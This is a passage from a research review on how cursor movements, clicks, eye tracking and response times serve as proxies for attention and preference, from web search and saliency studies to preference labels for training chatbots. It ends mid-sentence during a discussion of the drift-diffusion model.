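Navalpakkam and colleagues recorded the cursor and eye movements of 26 people on Google pages, some of which had an information panel to the right of the results. From moment to moment, the cursor's position explained less than 5% of the variation in gaze position, horizontally or vertically. But when the researchers divided the page into six areas and added up the time spent in each, the cursor's share of time explained 89% of the variation in the eyes' share. Some of this strong relationship comes from how widely the shares varied, since the top three results took over 60% of the time and the bottom four under 5%.

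The cursor averages also systematically understated differences in attention. Without the panel, the space on the right was blank, and people looked at it less than 1% of the time. Their cursors were there 9% of the time because some people left them there while reading. With the panel, gaze time rose to 13% and cursor time to 15%. An analyst with only the cursor log would correctly conclude that the panel attracted attention but would put the increase at 6 percentage points instead of at least 12. The cursor averages also understated the difference between panels that contained the answer to the person's task and panels that did not. People looked at the useful panels 18% of the time and the others 8% of the time, while the cursor figures were 17% and 12%.

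Using the raw cursor position to estimate where a person was looking gave a vertical error of about 270 pixels. The best general model reduced this to 208 pixels for people it had no data on, and models fitted to individuals reduced it to 180. However, fitting a model to a person requires eye tracking for that person, which the cursor was supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers concluded that the cursor is useful for studying attention in aggregate but cannot replace an eye tracker for a single person on a single page.

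### Clicks as ratings and clicks as comparisons

A click is more deliberate than a cursor movement, and search engine developers have often treated it as a vote for the page. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) checked this interpretation against eye tracking and human judgment. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) extended the analysis. Cornell students answered ten questions with Google, using their own search terms. The eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of 34 students in the first phase and 16 of 22 in the second. Five other people then judged the results on each page, in random order, by how promising the titles and snippets looked.

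In the first phase, students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. This might mean that Google usually put the better result first, or that people favour whatever is at the top. To separate the two explanations, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for five students in the second phase. When these students clicked only one of the two, they chose the result the judges preferred 15 times out of 16 if it was displayed first, but only 7 times out of 17 if it was displayed second. Clicks therefore showed position bias, a tendency to favour a result because of where it is on the page. The numbers are small, but six students who saw Google's original order showed the same pattern. The 2005 paper attributed the effect to trust in Google. The 2007 version presents this as a conjecture, which is fairer, since the experiment shows that position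 matters but not why.

Another five students saw Google's results in reverse order. They clicked further down the page, at position 4.0 on average instead of 2.7, so the quality of the results did influence them. But the results they clicked were also worse, with an average rank of 2.45 on the judges' ranking, where 1 is best, compared with 2.10 for students who saw the normal order. This is quality bias, in which people choose the best of what they see and so accept worse results when the selection is weaker. A click therefore can't serve as an absolute rating, because people might click a page at the top of a poor list but skip the same page when it is second on a good one.

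Joachims and colleagues proposed reading clicks as comparisons instead. If someone clicks the third result but not the second, they probably saw the second and passed over it, so the rule treats a clicked result as preferred to any skipped result above it. Clicks on the first, third and fifth results would yield three preferences: the third over the second, and the fifth over both the second and the fourth. The rule accounts for position bias because it yields a preference only when the person went against the order on the page. Quality bias also matters less, since both results come from the same list.

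In the first phase, 80.8% of these preferences matched a judge's, while two judges matched each other 89.5% of the time. If the judges were equally accurate and all errors were independent, the judges would be right about 94% of the time and the rule about 85%. But the errors might not be independent, because students and judges had read the same snippets and a misleading one could have fooled both. In the second phase, judges therefore assessed the pages behind the links as well as the snippets. The rule agreed with their snippet judgments 83.1% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other (82.5%). It still agreed with their page judgments, which came closer to what searchers wanted, but less often (78.2%, compared with 86.4% between judges).

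The researchers tried several other rules, and reversing the results exposed the weak ones.

| Preferred result | Agreement with judges, Google's order | Agreement with judges, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked, over skipped results above it | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| Clicked, over an unclicked result just below it | 84.1% | 70.0% |
| Clicked later, over one clicked earlier | 67.2% | 28.6% |

With Google's order, preferring a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it looks like the best rule of the three, but much of its accuracy came from Google's ranking. Google usually put better results higher, so the rule would have been 62.4% accurate even for someone who always clicked the top result. The figures for the reversed order come from only five students and have wide margins of error, but the comparison shows why a validation study should include items on which the existing system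 is wrong.

The rule that a clicked result is better than those skipped above it has its own weaknesses. Every preference it produces favours the lower result, so a program that reversed every list would satisfy them all. The rule also assumes that people saw what they skipped. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second in 83% of cases and the first in 74%. These figures may be a little low, because the eye tracker sometimes missed a look even at the clicked result.

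About 40% of searches in the second phase led to no click. The eye recordings suggested that people had usually looked at the top two results before trying different search terms. The 2007 article therefore treats a result clicked in a later search as better than the top two from the earlier one. People who judged the pages agreed with 84.5% of these preferences, so searches without a click were still informative in this setting.

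### Pages that people read without clicking

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a search result on 15% of Google pages without an AI-written summary, but on only 8% of pages with one. The data are observational, and the two kinds of page may follow different kinds of questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. A missing click is also ambiguous because the person may have found the answer on the page or given up.

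Cursor movements can supply some of the information that clicks miss. Huang, White and Dumais logged searches by Microsoft employees and compared their cursor movements and clicks directly with trained judges' relevance ratings, without using gaze as an intermediate measure. In searches that led to clicks, a result's rating had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of searches in which people moved the cursor over it, and 0.42 with the share in which they clicked it. For 96 results from searches without clicks, where clicks provide no signal, a combination of cursor measures correlated weakly with the ratings, at 0.28.

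In the AdSERP recordings, participants had about a minute to pick a product they might buy from a Google results page, and they often looked at things they did not click. Edmonds found that they looked at 99.7% of the advertising carousels at the top of the page, which received only 10% of the clicks. They looked at 44% of the "People also ask" boxes but clicked on them only twice in the whole collection. The carousels were large and always visible without scrolling, which partly explains the gap. The recordings date from 2022 and 2023, before Google introduced its AI summaries.

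Cursor and gaze were on average 373 pixels apart in these recordings, about twice the 178 pixels of the 2011 study. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the older average covers only logged cursor readings, which came mostly from a moving cursor, and the mismatch that Edmonds found between screen and document positions may have inflated the newer one. Despite this distance, Latifzadeh and colleagues could predict from five seconds of cursor movement whether someone had paid above-median attention to the ads listed among the results. Their model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 93% for these ads and at best 73% for the more prominent display ads. The model also received each ad's size and position, which may predict attention by themselves. The researchers split the searches at random, so the same people could appear in both training and test data,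 which made the test easier than predicting gaze for someone new.

A model with the same design scored only 56% and 69% on an older dataset in which people reported their own attention. Latifzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that self-reports are noisier than eye recordings. That is plausible, but the datasets also differed in their participants and pages.

A new layout can also make clicks misleading. Treating a clicked result as better than the skipped ones above it makes sense if people read from top to bottom. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) used eye recordings to check assumptions that researchers had carried over from web search to carousel pages, where items sit in rows that slide sideways. All of those assumptions failed. A developer who shows two chatbot answers side by side would also need new evidence of what people read before choosing.

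### Where people look and what they conclude

Recording cursor and eye movements together can show where someone was looking, but not what they thought of it. When Navalpakkam and colleagues tested information panels, people looked at the panel for about a second whether or not it contained the answer they needed. But their search ended 0.9 seconds after they visited a useful panel and 2.8 seconds after they visited a useless one. A long look can mean interest, confusion or doubt, and so can a cursor that lingers on a chatbot's answer.

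Separate relevance judgments help, but the judges are not the people who searched. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) used data from the Chinese search engine Baidu to test ranking programs trained on clicks against expert assessments. All of them did worse than simple baselines such as BM25, a formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query. Standard corrections for position bias brought no clear improvement. Clicks may be a poor proxy for relevance, or clicks and experts may measure partly different things. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) notes that clicks also reflect a page's authority and usefulness.

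*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) came closer to the expert assessments by learning from how far down the list people had inspected the results, instead of treating every unclicked result as a bad one. That supports the first explanation, because the behaviour evidently contained information that the click-trained programs had missed. The second explanation remains possible because nobody recorded what each searcher considered relevant, so the expert assessments cannot show which ranking would have served that person best.

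## Mouse clicks on blurred images compared with eye fixations

On an ordinary web page, people can read without touching the mouse, so a still cursor reveals little about where they are looking. Vision researchers have therefore blurred images and made people use the mouse to sharpen one small part at a time. They can collect this proxy signal online and compare it with fixations, the pauses of the eye on one spot, recorded from other people in a laboratory. Because the two signals come from different people, the comparison shows whether two groups attend to the same parts of an image on average, not whether one person's clicks match that person's gaze.

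The two best-known methods, SALICON and BubbleView, both appeared in 2015, and the main validation of BubbleView followed in 2017. The developers of both wanted data for saliency models, which predict where people will look in an image. *SALICON* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) put the price of a laboratory eye tracker at $30,000 to $80,000. Webcams were another option, but *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) described them as less accurate and noted that they film people's faces.

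### How the two methods work

SALICON imitates the way human vision gets coarser away from the point of gaze. The image is sharpest at the cursor, and at a distance of d pixels its relative resolution is

2.5 / (2.5 + d/7.5)

Resolution drops to half about 19 pixels from the cursor and to a fifth at 75 pixels. The software redraws the image whenever the mouse moves. In a laboratory trial, 16 people explored 700 photographs for five seconds each, told only to move the cursor wherever they wanted to look. Jiang and colleagues then used Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to collect cursor movements from 60 people for each of 10,000 photographs. To check the workers, they included four images with existing eye-tracking data in every batch of 40.

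A moving cursor also crosses areas the viewer isn't trying to see, so the researchers discarded the half of each person's cursor readings recorded when the cursor was moving fastest and pooled the rest.

BubbleView uses a simpler method. Kim and colleagues blurred the whole image evenly, enough to make text unreadable, and each click revealed a sharp circle, with a radius of 30 pixels on photographs. Click data needs less cleaning because people click deliberately, but clicking is slow. People made about 13 clicks on a photograph in ten seconds, while eye-tracked viewers made nine fixations in three seconds.

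To compare clicks with fixations, the researchers turned each set into a map. They placed a soft-edged blob on every click or fixation and added the blobs together, so each map is highest where its clicks or fixations are densest. The width of a blob corresponds to about one degree of the visual field, which allows for the small area the eye sees sharply and for the eye tracker's error.

### From two maps to a percentage

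Kim and colleagues used two scores. CC is the ordinary correlation between the click map and the fixation map, and is 1 if they are identical. Normalised scanpath saliency, or NSS, compares the click map with the individual fixations. Suppose the values on a click map have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and viewers looked at three points with values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. These points are one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, so the NSS is their average, 2. A click map no better than chance has an NSS of 0.

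NSS has no fixed maximum, and nobody can predict fixations well if viewers look at different things. The researchers therefore measured how consistent the eye-tracked viewers were. For each viewer, they built a map from the other viewers' fixations and scored it on that viewer's own. Dividing the clicks' NSS by this consistency score gives a percentage. On one set of data visualisations, clicks scored 1.27 and the viewers' consistency was 1.42, which gives 89%.

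Kim and colleagues describe this as the percentage of fixations that the clicks account for, which is shorthand for a ratio of two scores that can exceed 100%. A good proxy can beat the noise ceiling used here, because that ceiling measures how well one small group predicts another person. For example, the saliency model in Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge's *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) scored an NSS of 2.53 on the eye-tracking dataset COCO-Freeview, which is 111% of the viewers' consistency score of 2.28.

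The percentage also overstates how good a proxy is when the eye-tracking study was small, because a map built from a few viewers is an unreliable predictor of where another viewer will look. BubbleView's reference data came from 33 viewers for visualisations, 15 for photographs and 11 for web pages.

### Results for different images and tasks

The validation of BubbleView consisted of 10 experiments, with 28 combinations of settings, on five collections of images. The main comparisons with eye tracking used three of these collections.

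| Images | Task for the people clicking | People per image | CC | Clicks' NSS as a share of viewers' consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data visualisations | Describe the image, no time limit | 10 | 0.82–0.86 | 89–90% |
| Photographs | Look freely for 10 seconds | 12 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Web pages | Look freely for 10 seconds | 12 | 0.52–0.57 | 65–72% |
| Web pages | Look freely for 30 seconds | 12 | 0.57–0.63 | 71–78% |
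| Web pages | Describe the page, no time limit | 12 | 0.63 | 79% |

With more people, the share rose to 92% for visualisations and 80% for photographs. The photographs score almost as well as the visualisations on CC but clearly worse on the adjusted NSS.

The better results for visualisations can't be attributed to the images alone, because the task and the viewing time also differed. People described each visualisation for about three minutes but looked freely at each photograph for ten seconds. Kim and colleagues tried both tasks on the same web pages, which helps to separate these influences. With a 30-pixel circle, 30 seconds of free viewing reached 78% and describing the page reached 79%. The task therefore made little difference once people had enough time, although describing the page gave better maps when there were fewer than 12 participants.

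Time mattered more, particularly with a small circle. Going from 10 to 30 seconds raised the score from 65% to 78% with a 30-pixel circle, but only from 70% to 71% with a 70-pixel one, because each click with the larger circle uncovers much of the page. A map based on 10 to 15 people costs $0.53 to $0.79 per image with 30 seconds of free viewing and $3.34 to $5.00 with written descriptions. The descriptions look expensive for a single percentage point, though they also let the researcher spot participants who did not take the task seriously.

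Clicks matched eye fixations most closely when the researchers averaged over many images. The researchers ranked types of visualisation element, such as titles, axes and legends, by how much attention each received across 202 visualisations. The rankings from clicks and fixations had a correlation of 0.96.

Kim and colleagues also compared clicks with explicit judgments, using 51 posters and advertisements on which other workers had marked the parts they considered important. Within a design, the rankings from clicks and judgments correlated at 0.60 on average. The blur caused some of the mismatches. In one design, people seldom clicked on a drawing of an eye because they could make it out despite the blur, and in another they missed a note that had faded into the background. People click where they want a clearer view, which is related to attention and importance but not the same as either.

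Results vary even more for moving images. In *Are All the Frames Equally Important?*, Sidorov, Pedersen and colleagues (2020) let 30 people sharpen part of a blurred ten-second video for at most four seconds per showing. Agreement with eye fixations ranged from an NSS of 0.18 for leaves in the wind to 2.66 for a suffocating diver. They did not divide the scores by the viewers' consistency, so the leaves may have scored low only because people had no reason to look at any particular spot.

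### Predicting the score with unlimited participants

BubbleView's clicks fell short of the viewers' consistency in every comparison with eye tracking. To find out whether more participants would close the gap, Kim and colleagues drew random groups of n people, scored each group's map, and fitted a curve to the average scores:

f(n) = a × n^b + c

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and c is the predicted score for an unlimited number of people. On photographs, clicks from 12 people scored 2.61 and clicks from 54 people scored 2.69, and the curve levels off at about 2.75. These scores are 78%, 80% and 82% of the viewers' consistency score of 3.35.

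Averaging over more people would remove only the random part of the shortfall. An unlimited crowd would gain four percentage points over 12 people, and the remaining 18 points are systematic error. The systematic error is probably larger than that, because the calculation compares an unlimited number of clickers with maps made from 14 eye-tracked viewers, and maps made from more viewers would have predicted fixations better.

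The 95% confidence interval for the limit, 2.742 to 2.754, is too narrow to take at face value. The points on the curve come from overlapping groups of the same people looking at the same 51 photographs, so the interval probably reflects how closely this curve fits those points, not how much the limit would change with other photographs or another type of curve.

The limit also depends on the set-up, and a better design can raise it. On web pages, giving people 20 more seconds raised the score by up to 13 points without adding participants. On visualisations, 10 to 15 people already achieved 97% to 98% of the predicted limit, so recruiting more would have wasted money.

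Developers could apply the same method to preference labels by comparing the majority vote of one, three, five and more crowd workers with doctors' verdicts to see where agreement levels off. If agreement is still rising, more labels will help. If it has levelled off well below the noise ceiling, the money would be better spent on changing the instructions, the time allowed or the labellers.

### What the mouse gets wrong

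Most of the systematic error seems to come from using a mouse rather than from careless online workers. On the photographs that Kim and colleagues used, 12 people using SALICON in a laboratory scored 2.61, while 12 online workers scored 2.52 and 92 online workers scored 2.61. Supervision improved the data about as much as 80 extra workers did, but the laboratory group still scored far below 3.35.

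Clicks differ from fixations partly because people's eyes tend to return to the centre of an image whatever it shows, while BubbleView's clicks had no such tendency. SALICON's cursor movements showed this tendency about as strongly as fixations did, but its software placed the cursor at the centre at the start of each image, which may partly explain the agreement.

How much users attend to text also depends on the design. Jiang and colleagues found that SALICON users missed small, distant text because it was too blurred to notice. BubbleView users clicked disproportionately often on text because they could not read it otherwise. Since these two versions of the same idea had opposite biases, validating one provides little evidence about the biases of the other.

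*Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed et al., 2017) examined SALICON's errors in more detail, using the 700 photographs from its laboratory trial. Labels on these photographs mark twelve attributes, such as whether a region contains text, a face, a moving object or an object someone is touching. Across the attributes, the average attention of online mouse users correlated at 0.94 with that of eye-tracked viewers. But eye-tracked viewers looked at faces more than at moving objects, while mouse users did the opposite. Mouse users also gave less attention to text and emotional faces, and more to things that can be tasted, smelled or handled. Agreement was worst in the background of the photographs.

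Mouse users were also less consistent with one another. The researchers measured this with the shuffled AUC (sAUC), the probability that a map gives a higher value to a point where people looked in this image than to a point where they looked in other images. Guessing scores 0.5. When one person's data was compared with everyone else's, the average sAUC was 0.76 for eye tracking and 0.61 for the mouse.

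Tavakoli and colleagues also report that even 90 mouse users can't match 15 eye-tracked viewers, and that using more than 40 or 50 mouse users helps little. The first finding is partly a result of the test's design, because the reference map came from those same 15 viewers and so their combined data matches it perfectly. A fairer test leaves out the viewer whose fixations it tries to predict. Jiang and colleagues had used this kind of test and found a much smaller gap, with an sAUC of about 0.86 for mouse maps and 0.89 for eye-tracking maps.

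### Good enough for training, risky for ranking

Tavakoli and colleagues then tested how these errors affect a saliency model. They trained a neural network called OpenSalicon on the 700 photographs, once with eye-tracking data and once with mouse data from online users. They tested both versions on eye-tracking data for about a thousand other photographs.

| Training data | sAUC | SIM |
|---|---|---|
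| Eye tracking | 0.715 | 0.390 |
| Online mouse users | 0.717 | 0.364 |

The difference in sAUC was not statistically significant, but the difference in SIM was. SIM measures how much two attention maps overlap when both are scaled to the same total, and is 1 for identical maps. The model trained on mouse data was therefore just as good at predicting which places attract attention, but worse at estimating how much each place attracts. In the paper's examples, it marks areas that are too large. In a second test, on held-out photographs from the original 700, it was also worse at predicting attention to faces, so it had learned some of the mouse users' bias.

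Both versions had the same number of training images. Mouse data is much cheaper, so a developer with a fixed budget could buy far more of it, and the version trained on mouse data might well do better if the two budgets were equal.

Mouse data were less reliable for ranking models. The researchers ranked eight saliency models by their average position on three scores: sAUC, SIM and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which penalises a model heavily for predicting almost no attention in places where people looked. They made one ranking from eye-tracking data, a second from mouse data for the same photographs, and a third from eye-tracking data for a different set called MIT300. The two eye-tracking rankings had a correlation of 0.95 despite using different photographs, while the eye and mouse rankings for the same photographs had a correlation of only 0.73.

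With only eight models, the rank correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.95, which is too wide for a firm conclusion. Nearly all the disagreement between the rankings comes from two models. OpenSalicon, which the researchers had trained on eye-tracking data for this test, fell from first place on eye data to joint fourth on mouse data, and an older model called GBVS rose from fifth to second. The other six stayed in the same order.

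Calculating the correlations separately for each score, from the rounded figures that Tavakoli and colleagues published, shows where the problem lies.

| Score used to rank the models | Eye and mouse data, same photographs | Eye data, different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| sAUC | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| SIM | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KL | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| All three, as published | 0.73 | 0.95 |

On sAUC and SIM, switching from eye to mouse data changes the model ranking only slightly more than switching photographs does, but on KL, OpenSalicon drops from best to second worst. A likely reason is that mouse users differ more from one another, which spreads their combined attention over a larger area. A model trained on eye data concentrates its predictions in a smaller area, and KL heavily penalizes it for the places it leaves out.

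This largely explains why the early papers disagreed. Jiang and colleagues called mouse tracking "a good replacement of eye tracking in model evaluation", while Tavakoli and colleagues advised against comparing models on mouse data alone. Jiang and colleagues had ranked seven models by sAUC only, and the later figures largely support their conclusion for that score. Tavakoli and colleagues' caution is still sound, because a developer may not know beforehand which scores a proxy will distort.

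There is even less conflict with Kim and colleagues, who described BubbleView's clicks as a reasonable approximation to fixations. They also tested SALICON on some of the photographs that Tavakoli and colleagues used and found that 92 of its online users reached only 78% of the viewers' consistency. Both papers found a gap that extra participants did not close. Kim and colleagues were thinking mainly of designers and psychologists who want to know which parts of an image matter, and a proxy with this gap can still be useful to them.

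The difference in spread explains how a proxy can be good enough to train a model but not to rank several. It made one model's maps somewhat too diffuse in training, but in a ranking it helps models that produce diffuse maps and hurts those that produce tight ones, much as a crowd's preference for a certain style can favour one chatbot over another.

The training result also offers only limited reassurance about RLHF. OpenSalicon learned to imitate the mouse data, much as a reward model learns to predict preference labels, but nobody then trained a second model to produce images that OpenSalicon would score highly, which is the step where overoptimisation occurs.

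### Mouse data in recent saliency models

Developers still train saliency models on mouse data. Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVAM*, trained a model on six datasets, with SALICON supplying 10,000 of the roughly 15,500 training images. The model outperformed earlier ones on most of the eye-tracking datasets. Kümmerer and colleagues trained their model first on SALICON and then on eye-tracking data, and it set new records on three eye-tracking benchmarks. Neither paper reports how well its model would have done without the mouse data, so these results are evidence that the practice is common but don't show how much it helps.

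Recent results also give some support to the warning about rankings. On COCO-Freeview, which uses eye tracking, Kümmerer and colleagues report that the model DeepGaze IIE beats another model, UNISAL, on all seven scores. In the figures that Hooshanfar and colleagues collected for SALICON's mouse data, UNISAL is ahead on two of five scores, CC and SIM. This is only one pair of models, and the reversal may reflect differences in their training data.

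In the most informative recent test, Kümmerer and colleagues trained a version of their model on five eye-tracking datasets and no mouse data, then applied it to the mouse data in SALICON. They measured its information gain, which is how much better it predicts each recorded point than a baseline that uses only where people tend to look in general.

| Version of the model | Information gain on SALICON, in bits per recorded point |
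|---|---|
| Trained on eye tracking only | −0.03 |
| Same model, with fewer than 20 settings adjusted to SALICON | 0.26 |
| Trained on SALICON | 0.31 |

Without adjustment, the model was slightly worse than the baseline. Part of this comes from switching datasets rather than from using a mouse, because models also lost more than 40% of their information gain when the researchers moved them from one eye-tracking dataset to another. Laboratories differ in their images, viewing times and screens, and a single eye-tracking dataset is an imperfect reference for where people look.

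The adjustable settings control simple things, such as how strongly attention favours the centre, how widely it spreads and how large the relevant details are. Adjusting them closed 85% of the gap, which suggests that developers can measure and correct much of the difference between mouse and eye data. The correction may also need little expensive data, since about 50 images were enough to get nearly the full benefit of adapting the model to new eye-tracking datasets.

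However, they tested going from eye data to mouse data, and a developer with mouse data would need to go the other way. Another approach is to give the model the source of each example. Hooshanfar and colleagues describe an earlier model, SUM, that receives both the source and the type of image, so it can learn from both kinds of data without treating them as the same. Either method needs some eye-tracking data. Adjusting a few general settings is also unlikely to correct a preference for moving objects over faces, and Kümmerer and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not capture differences in what people find interesting.

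## Cursor, gaze and response time as signs of preference between AI answers

In web search, researchers mostly used the cursor to estimate where a person was looking. Some researchers now use cursor movements, gaze and response time to predict which of two AI answers a person prefers. They usually check these predictions against the person's stated choice. If the predictions were accurate enough, developers could get preference labels from ordinary use, when very few people press a rating button.

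### Cursor and webcam gaze on chatbot answers

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, built a website where Mechanical Turk workers questioned chatbots. Workers picked Wikipedia topics they had probably heard of but did not know well, and asked at least three questions about each. In 695 comparisons, the site showed answers from two of four well-known language models side by side, and the worker chose the better one. Other tasks showed one answer at a time. About ten times a second, the site logged the cursor's position and an estimate of the worker's gaze from their webcam. The researchers kept 59 of 83 workers, based on how much usable gaze data each produced and how well they summarised what they had read. 27 people did 80% of the tasks.

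Reading styles varied as much as they had in web search. Some workers read steadily to the end, some kept jumping back, and some barely read the answer. Cursor and gaze were weakly related on short answers but strongly related on longer ones, because workers had to move the cursor into the text box to scroll. Some of the cursor's value therefore comes from this page design and might disappear on a page that scrolls differently, and phones have no cursor to record.

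The researchers turned each recording into features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest character the worker reached. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice from these features and the lengths of the question and answers. For comparison, they trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to predict the choice from the text alone. They then trained other language models on the predicted choices, as a second measure of each signal's value.

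| Source of the preference labels | Match with workers' choices | Score gain after training (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Webcam gaze and text lengths | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Cursor and text lengths | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Cursor, gaze and text lengths | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The improvement from 55.5% to 64.2% is probably overstated, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including the ones they later used for testing. Without that selection, the random forest reached 60.7%. When they gave the features to ModernBERT as extra text, its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 59.0%. A gain of four or five percentage points is a safer estimate. Even that may be slightly high, because some features cover the time when workers were entering their ratings, and the cursor's path to the rating buttons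 could reveal their choice. With 695 comparisons, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is almost four points, so the ranking of cursor above gaze is uncertain.

Larger models also struggled to predict these choices from the text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 53% right. The answers came from capable chatbots and seldom contained errors that would be obvious to someone new to the topic. The workers may have had real but personal preferences, or many of their choices may have been close to arbitrary. Each worker asked their own questions, so no second person judged the same pair, and there is no noise ceiling to help decide between these explanations.

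The signals were much less useful for rating a single answer. When workers scored answers from 1 to 5, the cursor, gaze and length features explained only about 5% of the variation in their scores. Chang and colleagues point out that some workers are more lenient than others and that workers rarely varied their scores within a session. Clicks in web search also worked better as comparisons than as ratings.

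### Training on the predicted preferences

For the training test, the researchers trained eight open models with roughly one to four billion parameters, first to imitate the chatbots' answers and then with a form of direct preference optimisation that gives more weight to confident labels. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each model's answers to 300 questions before and after the second step. The standard error of each gain in the table is about 0.05.

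Cursor-based labels produced nearly three times the gain of text-based labels and did better in six of the eight models. The absolute difference is about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

Surprisingly, predictions of the workers' choices made better training labels than the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues attribute this to confidence, since a bare choice does not show how sure the worker was, and they had to use a simpler training method for the bare choices. The predictions may also have smoothed out some of the workers' random errors. It is also surprising that adding gaze to the cursor data improved the predictions but cut the training gain almost in half. Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the webcam data caused this. A developer who had picked the signal with the highest accuracy would have picked the wrong one for training.

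The researchers also ran a small human evaluation, using 30 questions and one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Raters searched the internet to verify a claim from each answer before judging it. They gave the model trained on cursor-and-gaze labels a higher overall score than its earlier version in 37% of judgments and a lower one in 15%. The model trained on text-based labels scored higher than its earlier version in 25% and lower in 32%. These results support the claim that behaviour adds something useful, but the raters did not assess the cursor-only version, which had the largest gain. Their overall scores were also only weakly correlated with one another (0.25 and 0.35).

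A more basic limit is that a predictor based on cursor movements, unlike an ordinary reward model, can't score an answer until a person has read it. Each round of RLHF would therefore require new recordings, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. This makes their method better suited to labelling pairs that users have already seen than to replacing the reward model.

### Gaze recorded in the laboratory

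Webcam gaze tracking is imprecise, which alone might explain its modest contribution. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) used a laboratory eye tracker. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images with the prompt that produced them, chose the better image with an arrow key, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The 1,800 choices took an average of 11 seconds each.

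For most of that time, people divided their attention almost evenly between the two images. About a second before pressing the key, their gaze began to shift towards the image they would choose, and at the moment of choice they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade. Guessing that people would choose the last image they looked at was right 76% of the time, against 50% for chance. A model that used the other gaze measures, without the last fixation, predicted 68% of choices by people whose data it had not been trained on. Those measures differed only slightly between the two images, with people looking at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13.

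Better equipment therefore helps, but it doesn't save much money. The most informative glance comes about a second before the person presses a key, and the key press is cheaper to record and more accurate. So Papadopoulos and colleagues call it premature to train reward models on gaze without explicit labels.

They see more promise in using gaze to estimate how sure people are. The number of times people's eyes switched between the two images separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "not confident". The gap between the two signals is smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on a cutoff. Given one confident and one less confident choice, the number of switches ranks them correctly 70% of the time and response time 66%. Response time needs no eye tracker, so it may be better value. Developers could use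 either signal to give doubtful labels less weight or send them for a second opinion.

Gaze may signal preference differently when people read text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people reading pairs of chatbot answers to 360 prompts, one answer after the other. Readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers, but the effect was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences follow a normal distribution, guessing that the answer read more slowly was rejected would be right about 58% of the time.

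This seems to contradict the image study, in which people spent longer on what they preferred, but the two studies used different measures. The preferred answers here were longer, and people may skim long texts, which would lower the time per word. A reader may also slow down because a sentence is confusing. The labels in this analysis came from the people who built the original collection of answers, not from the 24 readers, so the analysis does not show how readers' gaze relates to their own preferences.

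### Gaze generated from the text

Eye tracking is too expensive for the many thousands of answer pairs that a reward model needs. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues used models that predict eye movements from text instead of tracking anyone's eyes. These models were trained on recordings of people reading ordinary English, and they estimate, for example, how long a reader would spend on each word. The researchers gave these estimates to a reward model along with the text.

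The tests covered three base models and two collections of human preferences. On 416 test pairs from OASST1, accuracy rose from about 66% without the estimates to between 70% and 72% with the best version for each model. On 364 pairs from HelpSteer2, it rose from about 54% to between 59% and 62%. The "over 10%" improvement in the paper's summary is relative to the starting accuracy; the largest gain on these two collections was nine percentage points. On a third benchmark, one model's accuracy rose by 47% in relative terms, from 41%, which is worse than guessing between two answers, to 61%.

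The result is harder to interpret than a gain from recorded gaze. The estimates come entirely from text the reward model already has, so they contain nothing about what a particular person thought of the answer. They may still have helped by indicating which words readers dwell on, particularly as the reward models trained on only about 6,000 pairs. But the extra trainable layers that process the estimates could also have helped. Comparison with a reward model given scrambled estimates would separate these explanations, but comparison with one given no estimates does not.

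The OASST-ETC recordings allow a partial check, because the researchers also ran one of the same prediction models on the same answers. Reading time differed between preferred and rejected answers by 0.12 standard deviations in the generated data, compared with 0.20 in the real recordings. The number of fixations differed in the recordings but not reliably in the generated data. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that the prediction models need training on data from people evaluating chatbot answers.

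Generated gaze raises no privacy concerns for readers, as *Seeing Eye to AI* points out, but recorded signals do. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that someone could use gaze to infer people's preferences without their knowledge and manipulate them. Chang and colleagues worry that their results might encourage companies to track cursor or eye movements without consent. They saved no webcam video and anonymised the workers before releasing the data.

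### Response time and the strength of a preference

A preference label shows which answer a person chose but not whether the choice was easy. The drift-diffusion model, a well-supported account from psychology, explains why response time might show this. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts midway between two thresholds, one for each option. At every moment the total moves towards the better option's threshold at a rate proportional to the difference in value, plus a random jolt. The person decides when the total reaches either threshold, which takes longer when the options are closer in value.

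In the simplest version of this model, the probability of choosing each option follows the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models. If d is the difference between the two scores in that formula, the average decision time is

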